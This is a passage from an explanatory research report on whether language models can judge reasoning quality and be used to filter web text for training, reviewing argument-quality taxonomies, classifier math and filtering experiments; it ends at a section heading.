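# Can language models learn a general sense of reasoning quality and use it to filter text?

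## What "epistemic quality" means and how a general judge of it would be tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it, mostly from the web. Much of the web is spam, boilerplate and bad argument, so developers usually first run a quality filter, which scores each document and keeps only those above a threshold. Such a filter can reward correct grammar or a resemblance to encyclopedia articles. A more ambitious filter would score a document's reasoning, and would do so equally well across topics such as monetary policy and vaccines. It is an open question whether a language model can supply that score, either directly or through a smaller program trained on its ratings.

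The epistemic quality of a text is how well its evidence and reasoning support its claims, and how well its confidence matches that support. *Defining and educating critical thinking* (Pasquinelli, Farina et al., 2020) uses the phrase more broadly, to mean whether information has a good chance of corresponding to reality. Its criteria are plausibility given existing knowledge, support from good arguments and solid evidence, and a competent and disinterested source. The narrower definition covers only what a filter can find in the text, whereas plausibility and the merits of the source depend partly on information outside it.

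A claim can be more confident than its evidence justifies in two ways, which *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls scope and strength. Suppose a drug trial found a benefit in forty older men. A writer widens the scope of that result by extending it to everyone, and raises its strength by calling the benefit to older men certain.

It is unclear whether any human or machine has a general ability to spot such faults. Pasquinelli and colleagues review a long dispute over whether critical thinking carries over from one subject to another. Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2026) used language models to score school essays in *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, and they still treat the question as open.

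### Cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) presents a taxonomy of argument quality with three main parts. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes it as the taxonomy researchers most commonly adopt.

- Cogency is the logical side. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable (rationally worthy of belief), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to make drawing that conclusion rational.
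- Effectiveness is the rhetorical side. Argumentation is effective if it persuades its audience, and credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate language and good arrangement all contribute.
- Reasonableness is the dialectical side, the side that concerns discussion between people who disagree. Argumentation is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way its audience can accept, which includes answering the objections one could have foreseen.

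Epistemic quality is mostly cogency. It also includes how well a text handles foreseeable objections and how well its confidence matches its support. The taxonomy has no separate dimension for this last quality.

Cogency does not require truth. In formal logic an argument is sound only if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them by deduction, so a sound argument cannot end in a falsehood. Most arguments in ordinary prose are looser than that, and it is often unclear whether their premises are true, which is why Wachsmuth and colleagues work with acceptability instead. ("Sound" in the everyday sense, as in "sound reasoning", means cogent.)

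The three parts are easier to define separately than to rate separately. When three experts scored 304 posts from debate websites, their cogency scores correlated at 0.81 with effectiveness and at 0.78 with reasonableness, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This may be because good reasoning persuades, or because each rater formed an overall impression that influenced every score. Either way, a model that had learned only to predict persuasiveness would seem fairly good at predicting cogency on those posts. Testing whether a model can judge cogency itself requires texts whose cogency and persuasiveness differ.

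### Four specimen texts

All four texts below concern the age of the Earth and run to between 60 and 70 words, so neither topic nor length distinguishes them. The first, Cooling, follows an estimate that the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made in 1862. It reasons well to a false conclusion:

> Mines get hotter with depth, so heat is flowing out of the Earth. A globe that began molten would need between 20 and 400 million years to cool to its present state, given the measured rise in temperature and the conductivity of rock. We know of no source that replaces the lost heat. The Earth is therefore probably less than 400 million years old.

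Mountains reasons badly to a true one:

> The Earth is billions of years old. Nothing as big and worn as a mountain range could be young. People who give a smaller number usually have a religious reason, and nobody I have met has proved them right. My grandfather also thought it was billions, and he was hardly ever wrong. The matter is completely settled.

Coherence is polished nonsense:

> The age of the Earth is less a number than a conversation between matter and time. As decades of interdisciplinary scholarship have shown, geological duration does not simply pass; it accumulates, layering coherence upon coherence until the planet attains its characteristic depth. Seen in this light, the question of how old the Earth is resolves itself with remarkable elegance: it is exactly as old as its history.

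Zircon is clumsy but sound:

> ok so zircon crystals take in uranium when they form but not really any lead. uranium turn into lead at a steady speed, people measured it lots of times. so the lead you find in there now come from the uranium and how much there is tell you how long its been. oldest ones they dated is about 4.4 billion years. so earth got to be atleast that old

| Text | Conclusion | Rank by epistemic quality | Rank by style |
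|---|---|---|---|
| Zircon | true | joint first | fourth |
| Cooling | false | joint first | second |
| Mountains | true | third | third |
| Coherence | nothing to check | fourth | first |

The tie at the top holds only if one reads Cooling as a text of its time. A careful reader in 1862 could accept that nothing replaces the lost heat, but we now know that radioactive decay warms the Earth from within. A judge with modern physics in its training would mark that premise down, and it is hard to call this a mistake. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, write that an argument's arrangement probably shows in its language, but that judging whether its premises are acceptable requires knowledge of the topic. A judge of epistemic quality therefore needs some knowledge of the subject, and the line between judging reasoning and checking facts will always be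 a little blurred.

A fact-checker would pass Mountains and fail Cooling, but a judge of reasoning should do the opposite. Persuasiveness depends on the audience, and readers who already agree with Mountains may find it very persuasive. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes a judge of prose style alone, a fluency-rating prompt that instructs the model not to penalise false, implausible or unsupported claims. That instruction is sensible for measuring fluency, but a judge following it would rank Coherence highest.

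Educational value also differs from epistemic quality, since a table of irregular verbs can teach a lot without making an argument. Usefulness as training data is different too, because recipes and computer code may help a model even though they contain no arguments. One can establish this usefulness only by training a model on the text and measuring the result.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

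A text classifier learns from labeled examples, such as a thousand pages marked "well reasoned" and a thousand marked "poor". It converts each page into numbers, which may be simple word counts or the output of a neural network, and adjusts its internal weights until it separates the two groups as well as it can. It then gives each new page a score, often between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, such as 0.7, and the filter discards every page that scores below it.

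The labels are the weak point because nobody has a million pages of certified reasoning. Developers instead train on a proxy label, which stands in for the property they want. The label might record that a page belongs to a reference set, a small collection of texts that the developers assume to be good, or it might be a language model's rating. The classifier may then learn a shortcut feature, such as topic, length or tone, that predicts the label in training but isn't the property the developers want.

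An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to rate or compare texts. A prompt gives the criterion in words instead of through labelled examples. For instance, in one task from *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argumentation tasks, the model must label a claim as improvable or non-improvable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the main variants. The judge may see one text at a time, a pair or a whole list, and may return a score, a label or a ranking, with or without an explanation.

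Comparison in pairs has a catch for anyone who wants a filter. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into scores. It assigns each text a strength θ such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

This formula depends only on differences in strength, and the study compares arguments only with others on the same topic. The strength scores therefore have no common scale across topics, which a filter needs if it applies a single threshold to a whole corpus.

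A filter can make two kinds of error. If "keep" is the positive verdict, a false positive is a bad text that the filter keeps, and a false negative is a good text that it discards. If the threshold is set so that the top two texts in the table's style ranking survive, the filter keeps Coherence, a false positive, and discards Zircon, a false negative. Raising the threshold normally reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Here it would only add a false negative, because the next text removed would be Cooling, which is good.

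Researchers often condense such errors into one number, macro F1. For each class, they compute precision (the share of texts given the label that deserved it) and recall (the share of texts deserving the label that received it), then combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If 90 of 100 pages are poor and a classifier labels all 100 poor, it is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is about 0.95 for the poor pages and 0 for the good ones, so its macro F1 is about 0.47. Random guessing would score around 0.5 on two equally common classes and around 0.33 on three, so a score means little without the number of classes. Macro F1 also measures only agreement with the labels, not whether the labels measure what they are meant to.

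### Five tests of generality

The most common test uses held-out topics: researchers train the judge on some subjects and test it on others. Passing rules out the crudest shortcut, learning that pages about physics tend to be better than pages about celebrities, but not shortcuts that work across topics. Wachsmuth and Werner trained an older type of classifier on debate posts about 15 topics and tested it on a sixteenth, repeating this until each topic had been held out. On a scale from 1 to 3, always guessing the average cogency score gave a mean error of 0.44. Using all their text features reduced the error to 0.37, but so did using length alone, so a program that measured only length would have passed the test equally well.

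A held-out task test is harder, because the kind of judgement, or the dataset, is new as well. Ajjour and colleagues train a model on all but a few of their tasks and then test it on an unseen one, such as spotting personal attacks. Success suggests that the tasks have something in common and that the model has learned it, but this could still be a habit of the people who labelled the data, such as a liking for formal language. Failure is ambiguous too, because a model may recognise personal attacks but apply a different cutoff from the one used in the dataset.

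Both tests use only labelled text. A third test compares the scores with an outside standard, such as known right answers, later replications or the ratings of experts who have checked the evidence. The scores shouldn't match accuracy perfectly because, as Cooling shows, good reasoning sometimes ends in error. But across thousands of texts, better-reasoned ones should reach fewer false conclusions, so a score that doesn't correlate with accuracy would be suspect.

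Agreement with human raters is easier to obtain but is weaker evidence. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers have mostly validated LLM judges this way, although the human ratings may be inconsistent or poorly defined. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public sets used to check judges, so a judge can achieve part of its agreement without evaluating substance.

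A missing correlation can be just as hard to interpret. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the reasoning in 1,155 reviews of papers from three machine-learning conferences. The scores were not detectably related to whether the conference had accepted the paper as a poster, a spotlight or a talk. The scores may be poor, or acceptance may not measure how well the reviewers reasoned, since an excellent review can recommend either acceptance or rejection.

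The fourth test changes the style of a text and leaves its content alone. Putting Zircon into correct English should not move its score. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue that this is only half a test, because a judge that gave every text the same score would pass it. They measure two quantities:

- S, the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged;
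- R, the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict.

The constant judge has S = 1 and R = 0. Neither number limits the other, so making judges more stable might not make them any better at detecting changes in substance. Across seven LLM judges, compared at settings where S was at least 0.90, the researchers found S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. The judges' verdicts mostly stayed the same after harmless edits, but the judges also missed most of the edits that mattered. An edit's size doesn't show whether it matters. Deleting "probably" from Cooling looks like a small stylistic change, but it strengthens the claim and should lower the score. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore had people, not models, decide which way each edit should push the verdict.

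The last test is whether the judge resists writers who know how it scores. Once a high score brings readers, money or a place in a training corpus, people will write for the score, often with a language model's help. Chen, Wang and colleagues distinguish analytical form (numbers, quotations, visible steps from premise to conclusion) from epistemic function, which is the work of finding out whether something is true. Form is easy to produce. Their judge saw the reviews without the papers, so it could not have checked whether a precise-looking criticism was correct. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that the natural fluency of a reasoning chain helped mislead LLM judges into accepting wrong answers. Surviving one attack shows only that a filter can resist that attack at that level of effort, and the next writer may find another. It would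 be reassuring to find that the easiest way to raise the score is to supply better evidence, because then gaming the filter would do no harm.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Much of the disagreement about these filters comes from confusing two claims. The weak claim is that a model can remove obvious junk, such as spam, keyword lists, and garbled or machine-duplicated pages. Under the strong claim, a model can also rank serious texts on any subject by the quality of their reasoning.

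Shortcuts do little harm to the weak claim. If spam repeats itself, a filter that detects repetition works even if it understands nothing. The main thing to check is what else it removes, since a crude filter might well reject Zircon for its spelling. The strong claim fails if the judge relies on such a shortcut, because serious texts with good and bad reasoning can look alike on the surface. The strong claim also needs all five tests together. For instance, a judge that relies on length can pass the test on held-out topics but fail when someone pads a text without adding to it.

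Even detailed scores may mostly reflect a single crude impression. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked their judge to rate each review on nine qualities, including its handling of uncertainty and the specificity of its evidence, and one underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation. Such a score might be enough to filter out junk, so if a model trained on the filtered text improves, the improvement is compatible with the weak claim alone.

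## Training experiments with filtered web text

Developers usually judge a quality filter by training two models of the same size on the same number of tokens (words and word fragments), one on pages the filter kept and the other on a random sample of the same collection. If the first model scores higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, the developers keep the filter. This is a fair test of whether the filter helps training. Its implications for reasoning depend on how the developers built the filter and which questions the first model answered better.

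### How developers build the filters

The simplest method trains a classifier to tell two sets of text apart and needs no quality ratings. For GPT-3, a model published in 2020, the company OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a reference set from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The reference set included WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) describes how OpenAI used the classifier's scores to select pages. OpenAI drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. This almost always kept pages scoring near 1 and occasionally kept low-scoring ones, but the filter still discarded about 98.7% of the data. Nobody had checked the reasoning in WebText, so from that part of the reference set the classifier learned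 what Reddit users liked to share.

DCLM, a dataset that Li, Fang and colleagues released in 2024, uses the same method with a different reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) reports that this set consists of answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and OpenHermes, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. The classifier is fastText, a fast program that averages numerical codes for the words and short phrases on a page. It can detect that a page contains "because" and "isotope", but not whether the clause after "because" supports the one before it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that this filter, together with simpler rules and the removal of duplicates, leaves about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens.

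Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues also released FineWeb-Edu in 2024. They asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to score several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to predict those scores and ran it over the whole corpus, because running the large model on billions of pages would have cost too much. The prompt has the model add points one at a time. A page earns the third point if it is coherent and introduces concepts relevant to school curricula. Detailed reasoning appears only in the conditions for the fifth point, along with an easy-to-follow style. The standard version of the dataset keeps pages that score at least 3, so the mention of reasoning probably has little effect on which pages are kept.

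In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare texts instead of scoring them. They showed it two texts at a time and asked which was better on one of four qualities: writing style, required expertise, facts and trivia, or educational value. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a smaller model on these comparisons, so that it could score individual texts. None of the four qualities is about whether a text supports its claims.

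*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) rates text for reasoning, professionalism, readability and cleanliness, and combines these ratings with other quality scores into one weighted score. To choose the weights, the researchers trained many small models on differently weighted selections of text and looked for the weights they expected to give the lowest prediction error. The reasoning rating therefore counts only to the extent that it helps a model predict text. This is sensible for training a model, but it is the wrong way to weight reasoning in a filter meant to select good arguments for readers.

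The most explicit instructions come from Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*. Their general-purpose prompt tells the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to score a page from 0 to 5 on three weighted criteria:

- Linguistic quality counts for 40%. The prompt asks for "grammatical correctness, clarity, and structural coherence" and calls this the most important factor.
- Knowledge value also counts for 40%. Simple explanations of everyday facts qualify, and so do specialised articles.
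- Safety and reliability count for 20%. The page should be "factually sound (for its context), logical, and coherent", and free of hate speech, toxicity and dangerous instructions.

Logic is thus one item within the criterion with the smallest weight. A model that applied the weights literally would give 4 out of 5 to fluent, informative text with no reliability. Zircon, the clumsy but sound text about uranium and lead, would lose most of the marks available for language.

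Busa-Fekete and colleagues also found a way to use Gemini less. They convert each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and build a tree of clusters from broad to narrow. Gemini rates a sample of up to 100 pieces of text from a cluster. If the average rating is high enough, the algorithm keeps the whole cluster, and if it is low enough, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise it repeats the process on the smaller clusters inside. Gemini reads less than 10% of the text this way, and the algorithm keeps or discards the rest based on the ratings of other text in the same cluster. Cooling and Mountains, the good and bad arguments about the age of the Earth, might well fall in the same cluster and be kept or discarded together.

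### What a perfect classifier would learn

With a reference set, one can work out what the best possible classifier learns. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of pages from the reference set and the web. Let pHQ(x) be the probability of drawing page x from the reference set (HQ for "high quality"), and pLQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the web. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from the reference set is

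s(x) = ½ pHQ(x) / (½ pHQ(x) + ½ pLQ(x)) = pHQ(x) / (pHQ(x) + pLQ(x)).

A perfect classifier gives a page the score s = pHQ(x) / (pHQ(x) + pLQ(x)). This equals r / (1 + r), where r = pHQ(x) / pLQ(x) is the likelihood ratio. The score rises with r, so the classifier ranks pages by how many times more common they are in the reference set than on the web. Any feature that is more common in the reference set raises the score, whether or not the developers intended it to.

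In a hypothetical example, a reference set is 80% science and 20% politics, and 70% of its pages are sound (well reasoned). The web is 20% science and 80% politics, and 50% of its pages are sound. Topic and soundness are independent in each collection, so multiplying their shares gives the share of pages with each combination of the two.

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio r | Score s |
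|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound science | 56% | 10% | 5.6 | 0.85 |
| Unsound science | 24% | 10% | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| Sound politics | 14% | 40% | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Unsound politics | 6% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The classifier scores unsound science pages far above sound politics pages. Changing a page's topic from politics to science multiplies its ratio by 16, while changing its reasoning from unsound to sound multiplies it by only about 2.3. The classifier has learned something about soundness, since it ranks sound pages above unsound ones within each topic, but it has learned more about topic because topic better predicts a page's source.

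The effect on the filtered text depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the filter keeps only the science pages, all of them, and half of these are sound, the same share as in the unfiltered web. The developers therefore gain nothing in reasoning quality, even though their reference set was 70% sound and their classifier was perfect. A threshold of 0.2 would remove only unsound politics pages and raise the sound share to 83%. A threshold of 0.8 would keep only sound science pages, but it would also remove every sound page about politics.

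With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier correctly identifies the source of 80% of new pages. A program that looked only at topic would also be right 80% of the time, so the developers can't tell from this accuracy whether the classifier learned anything about soundness.

One remedy is to draw a web sample with the same mix of topics as the reference set. Topic then doesn't help predict which source a page came from, and the scores become 0.58 for sound pages and 0.38 for unsound ones. But developers would have to do the same for length, tone, format and any other feature that distinguishes the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues had this problem with length when they used OpenOrca, a collection of answers written with the help of GPT models. Its texts are shorter than typical web pages, and their classifier learned to treat short texts as high quality. Changing which lengths they drew from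 OpenOrca didn't remove the bias. It disappeared only when they matched the web sample to the shorter lengths.

If anything, the example overstates how well real filters work. A perfect classifier uses every clue in a page, whereas fastText uses only words and short phrases, which indicate a page's topic much more readily than the soundness of its reasoning.

### Removing noise

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether such filters select text that resembles the reference set. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a collection of 32 trillion tokens of web text, using five reference sets: OpenOrca; DCLM's mixture of OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five; a collection of mathematical web pages; KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich web pages; and the questions from ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark. For each reference set, they trained a classifier on embeddings and kept the top-scoring fraction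 of the web text. They then trained models with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 8 billion tokens. Every selection was large enough that no page had to be repeated in training, so the results reflect the choice of text rather than a shortage of it.

Stricter filtering generally improved the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy. With the mathematical reference set, however, accuracy fell again at the strictest selection, perhaps because the pages had become too specialised. So far, these results support the usual view that the filter finds text similar to the good reference text.

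The researchers then measured each model's loss on the reference set itself. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so it should be low for a model trained on text that resembles the reference set. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, loss fell steadily as the filter became stricter. With all the others, moderate filtering reduced the loss but strict filtering raised it again, and with OpenOrca and KnowledgePile the strictest selections gave a higher loss than no filtering. The models were improving at science questions while getting worse at predicting the text that was supposed to define quality.

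Both can happen because a page gets a high likelihood ratio only if it is common in the reference set and rare on the web. Strict filtering therefore drops the kinds of reference text that look like ordinary web text. In the worked example, a filter that keeps the top fifth of the web keeps no politics, although politics makes up a fifth of the reference set. A model trained on that selection would predict political pages poorly.

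To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the loss on the top-scoring part kept falling while the loss on the bottom part rose sharply. Averaging the ten curves gave the U shape. The top-scoring part was also closest to ARC-Easy in the embedding space. Further training on that part alone improved the ARC-Easy score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but the same amount of training on the full KnowledgePile did not. The researchers call this implicit filtering because the classifier in effect filters the reference set as well as the web.

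Two further experiments support the explanation. The first used a method designed to imitate the reference set's distribution as a whole. With OpenOrca as the reference set, this method gave a better loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but worse benchmark accuracy. The second experiment used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web text and treated that selection as a new reference set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this new set reached 50.1% accuracy. When the set was used to train a second classifier that kept only the top 1% of the web text, the resulting model reached 53.8%. If the reference set were the ideal training data and the filter only approximated it, training directly on the reference set should have given higher accuracy.

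In the last part of the study, Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether the classifier's score measures quality in any general sense. They proposed a condition that they call data-conditioning. One dataset is better conditioned than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. This can happen because training is imperfect, and clean examples can be easier to learn from than dirty ones. The researchers first created text of known quality by shuffling the tokens in a chosen share of a set of ordinary documents. With some exceptions at the extremes, models trained on mixtures with less shuffling did better even on the mixtures with more. The classifier's scores produced no such order. When the researchers divided the web text into bands by score, models trained on the middle bands predicted the top 5% and the bottom 30% better than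 models trained on those bands did.

They conclude that classifier filtering mainly brings training text closer to the benchmarks, and that it helps by removing bad data at scale, not by finding a small, high-quality subset. They also found that no reference set was best for every benchmark. These findings fit the weak claim from the start of the report, that a model can remove obvious junk, but do not support the strong one.

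The benchmark and loss results are more persuasive than the shuffling comparison. The researchers chose data-conditioning as the property to look for, but a filter could select for good reasoning without having it. A model trained on careful medical papers may predict celebrity gossip less well than a model trained on gossip, but that wouldn't make the papers worse examples of reasoning. The failure shows that the scores don't form a simple scale from noise to clean text, but it doesn't directly show that they ignore reasoning. Most of the experiments also used small models and a single benchmark, so the exact point at which filtering becomes too strict may differ for larger models.

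### Where the benefits appear

The benefits of filtering can be large. Li and colleagues used DCLM's filtered text to train a model with 7 billion parameters that correctly answered 64% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It scored 6.6 percentage points higher than the best earlier model trained on open data, and its training used 40% less computation. The two models differed in more than their quality filters, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the classifier.

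Busa-Fekete and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, changing only the filter for each model size and web collection. They trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 model with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on 172 billion tokens from one of three collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model when trained on text from FineWeb, the collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. ARC contains school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a description of everyday events. In WinoGrande, it must work out what a pronoun or blank refers to, and PIQA has questions about how to achieve simple physical goals.

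| Filter | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 71.1 | 63.1 | 78.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 48.5 | 68.6 | 60.6 | 78.2 |
| Clusters, educational prompt | 47.3 | 70.7 | 62.3 | 79.6 |
| Clusters, general prompt | 45.5 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 79.7 |

Filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised scores by 10.6 points on school science but lowered them by 2.5 points on both everyday events and pronouns. This pattern fits a filter that selected pages resembling school lessons better than one that raised the general standard of reasoning in the training text. The gain also depended on the dataset being filtered. On the Pile, an older dataset that already contains many curated sources, the same classifier slightly lowered the largest model's ARC score, from 38.2 to 37.8.

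One of the two prompts is about educational value and the other is about language, knowledge and reliability. Gemini's ratings were distributed quite differently under the two, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues found that the average benefit across eight benchmarks was about the same, between 1% and 5% of the original score depending on the collection and the model's size. The obvious explanation is that both prompts remove much of the same low-quality text. If so, the exact wording of the criterion matters less than one might expect, and adding a line about logic would probably not change the benchmark results much.

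The cluster method did at least as well as the FineWeb-Edu classifier in most comparisons, even though it judges most text by the ratings of other text in its cluster. Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that different language models supplied the ratings for the two methods, so it isn't clear how much of the result is due to clustering. Still, a filter can evidently improve training without assessing each argument separately. Small differences on MMLU mean little, because the 4-billion-parameter models scored between 25% and 31%, and guessing among its four options gives 25%.

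Filters can also raise benchmark scores by selecting text that contains or resembles the benchmarks. Godey and colleagues, who trained a family of French and English models called Gaperon in 2025, found that DCLM's classifier placed benchmark items in the top 5 percentiles of its scores. If copies of those questions are scattered across the web, a filter that keeps the top-scoring tenth of pages will keep nearly all the copies but only a tenth of everything else, so their share of the training text will grow almost tenfold. The model may then do better partly because its training text included more of the test questions. Even without copies, the filter may favor text that resembles benchmarks, because DCLM's reference set, like many benchmarks, consists largely of questions or instructions followed by helpful answers.

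Training data that improves a model of one size may not improve a model of another. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources. Their benchmarks included natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "All forty patients improved after taking the drug" implies that some patients improved, but not that the drug caused the improvement. Of the four kinds of task in the study, this comes closest to judging whether evidence supports a claim. Compared with RefinedWeb, a web collection filtered mostly by simple rules, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on these tasks by 5.0 percentage points in the smaller model but lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger one. It raised accuracy on science questions in both models,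 by 2.1 and 2.5 points respectively.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the models were more confident on the benchmarks where they were more accurate. On the inference tasks, the correlation between confidence and accuracy in the smaller model was 0.68 when trained on RefinedWeb and −0.12 when trained on FineWeb-Edu, even though FineWeb-Edu's filter had made the model more accurate. In the larger model, FineWeb-Edu raised the correlation by 0.16.

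Two model sizes are too few to show whether the reversal on inference tasks is a trend or an accident of these runs. RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu also differ in more than the educational filter. But developers often choose filters by testing them on small models, and a developer who had tested only the smaller model would have concluded that FineWeb-Edu improves performance on inference tasks.

Filtering too strictly can make models less accurate, as Gao found in 2021 when he tested GPT-3's filtering recipe. He trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text, chosen by filters that discarded between about 41% and 93% of the pages. As the filters got stricter, average accuracy across 13 tasks rose and then fell. Gao attributed this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. A stricter filter increasingly selects pages that share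 superficial features of the reference set instead of the quality the set was supposed to represent.

He checked this by counting pages that resembled two other kinds of good text, books and abstracts of medical papers. A filter for general quality should have increased the share of both as it discarded more junk. Instead, the share of book-like pages stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of the pages, then fell sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. Medical abstracts usually report a method and a result, so a filter for well-supported claims should keep many of them. The models and classifier in this experiment are old, but a better classifier trained on the same two sets of text would still have this problem, because it follows from the likelihood ratio.

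### Doing without a filter

Mohri and colleagues question whether filtering helps at all once developers have enough computing power. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it, ranging from a simple check for common English words to the full DCLM procedure. They then trained increasingly large models for longer periods, repeating the same text, and recorded the best loss reached with each version of the data.

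Unfiltered text gave the worst results when models were trained with little computation and the best when they were trained with a great deal. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on it than on any of the filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million, seemed unlikely ever to do as well on unfiltered text as on most of the filtered versions. The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from junk text without it interfering with what the model learns from the rest. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped larger models in the long run. Shuffling the words of "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, which is a clue that they are related.

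This result is only limited evidence against quality classifiers. The DCLM procedure kept just 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on the same text many times. On larger samples, Mohri and colleagues compared the unfiltered text only with their version of RefinedWeb, which uses simple rules and no quality classifier. Extrapolating from those runs, they estimate that training on all of DCLM's Common Crawl collection would work better than training on its RefinedWeb version once training uses around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs, and they expect filtering to remain important while computation is limited.

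*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang et al., 2025) is more favourable to filtering. With a suitable training recipe, up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can produce a better model than one pass over a collection ten times larger. The two findings are compatible, because Mohri and colleagues allow far more repetition of the unfiltered text. Together they suggest that the best filter for training changes with the compute budget, even though the quality of a page's reasoning stays the same.

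Mohri and colleagues name one kind of text that should harm even a large model: "non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality data". A filter based on topic and style would keep such text. To see how common false statements are, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from MMLU questions and asked GPT-5 mini whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it, and the other three subjects also had at least ten times as much support as contradiction. The researchers call this a very brief study. It covers only facts that appear in exams, so it is little help with contested questions, where bad arguments are probably more common.

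### From a better model back to the filter

If a model improves when trained on filtered text, the filter was useful, but it may not have detected good reasoning. The improvement could also come from removing spam, selecting text on the tested subjects, favouring the test's format, or keeping copies of the test questions. The studies above give evidence for the first three explanations and reason to worry about the fourth, and none of them isolates the effect of reasoning quality.

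To isolate the effect of reasoning quality, researchers could collect pairs of pages that match in topic, length, style and source but differ in how well they support their claims. They would train one model on the better page from each pair and another on the worse, then test both on subjects absent from the pairs. A consistent difference between the models would be hard to explain by spam or subject matter. But someone would have to decide which page in each pair is better reasoned. Doing that for billions of tokens would require a language model, and whether language models can judge reasoning quality is still in question.

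A disappointing training result also wouldn't show that a filter can't recognize good reasoning. Suppose a filter identified every sound page in the worked example. It would keep half of the web, and 80% of what it kept would be about politics. The topic-driven filter, with its threshold at 0.5, would keep only science pages, half of them badly reasoned. A model trained on the second filter's pages might easily score higher on a school science benchmark, even though the first filter made no mistakes about reasoning.

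## Rating arguments on new topics and new tasks

The most direct way to check a model's judgement of reasoning is to have it rate arguments that people have already rated and compare its ratings with theirs. The 2017 corpus from Wachsmuth and colleagues has 320 posts from debate websites, on 16 topics. Three experts rated each post as low, average or high on cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and the narrower qualities under each. *A Large-Scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2020) has 30,497 arguments, but its scores cover only overall quality.

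*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* uses a third collection, with 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Crowd workers compared pairs of arguments on the same topic and chose the better one separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Peczuh and colleagues collected ratings of 500 argumentative essays by American school students. Their coders rated each essay on a five-level scale for each of six subskills of critical thinking, such as evaluating the strength of evidence and answering counterarguments.

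### How far raters agree

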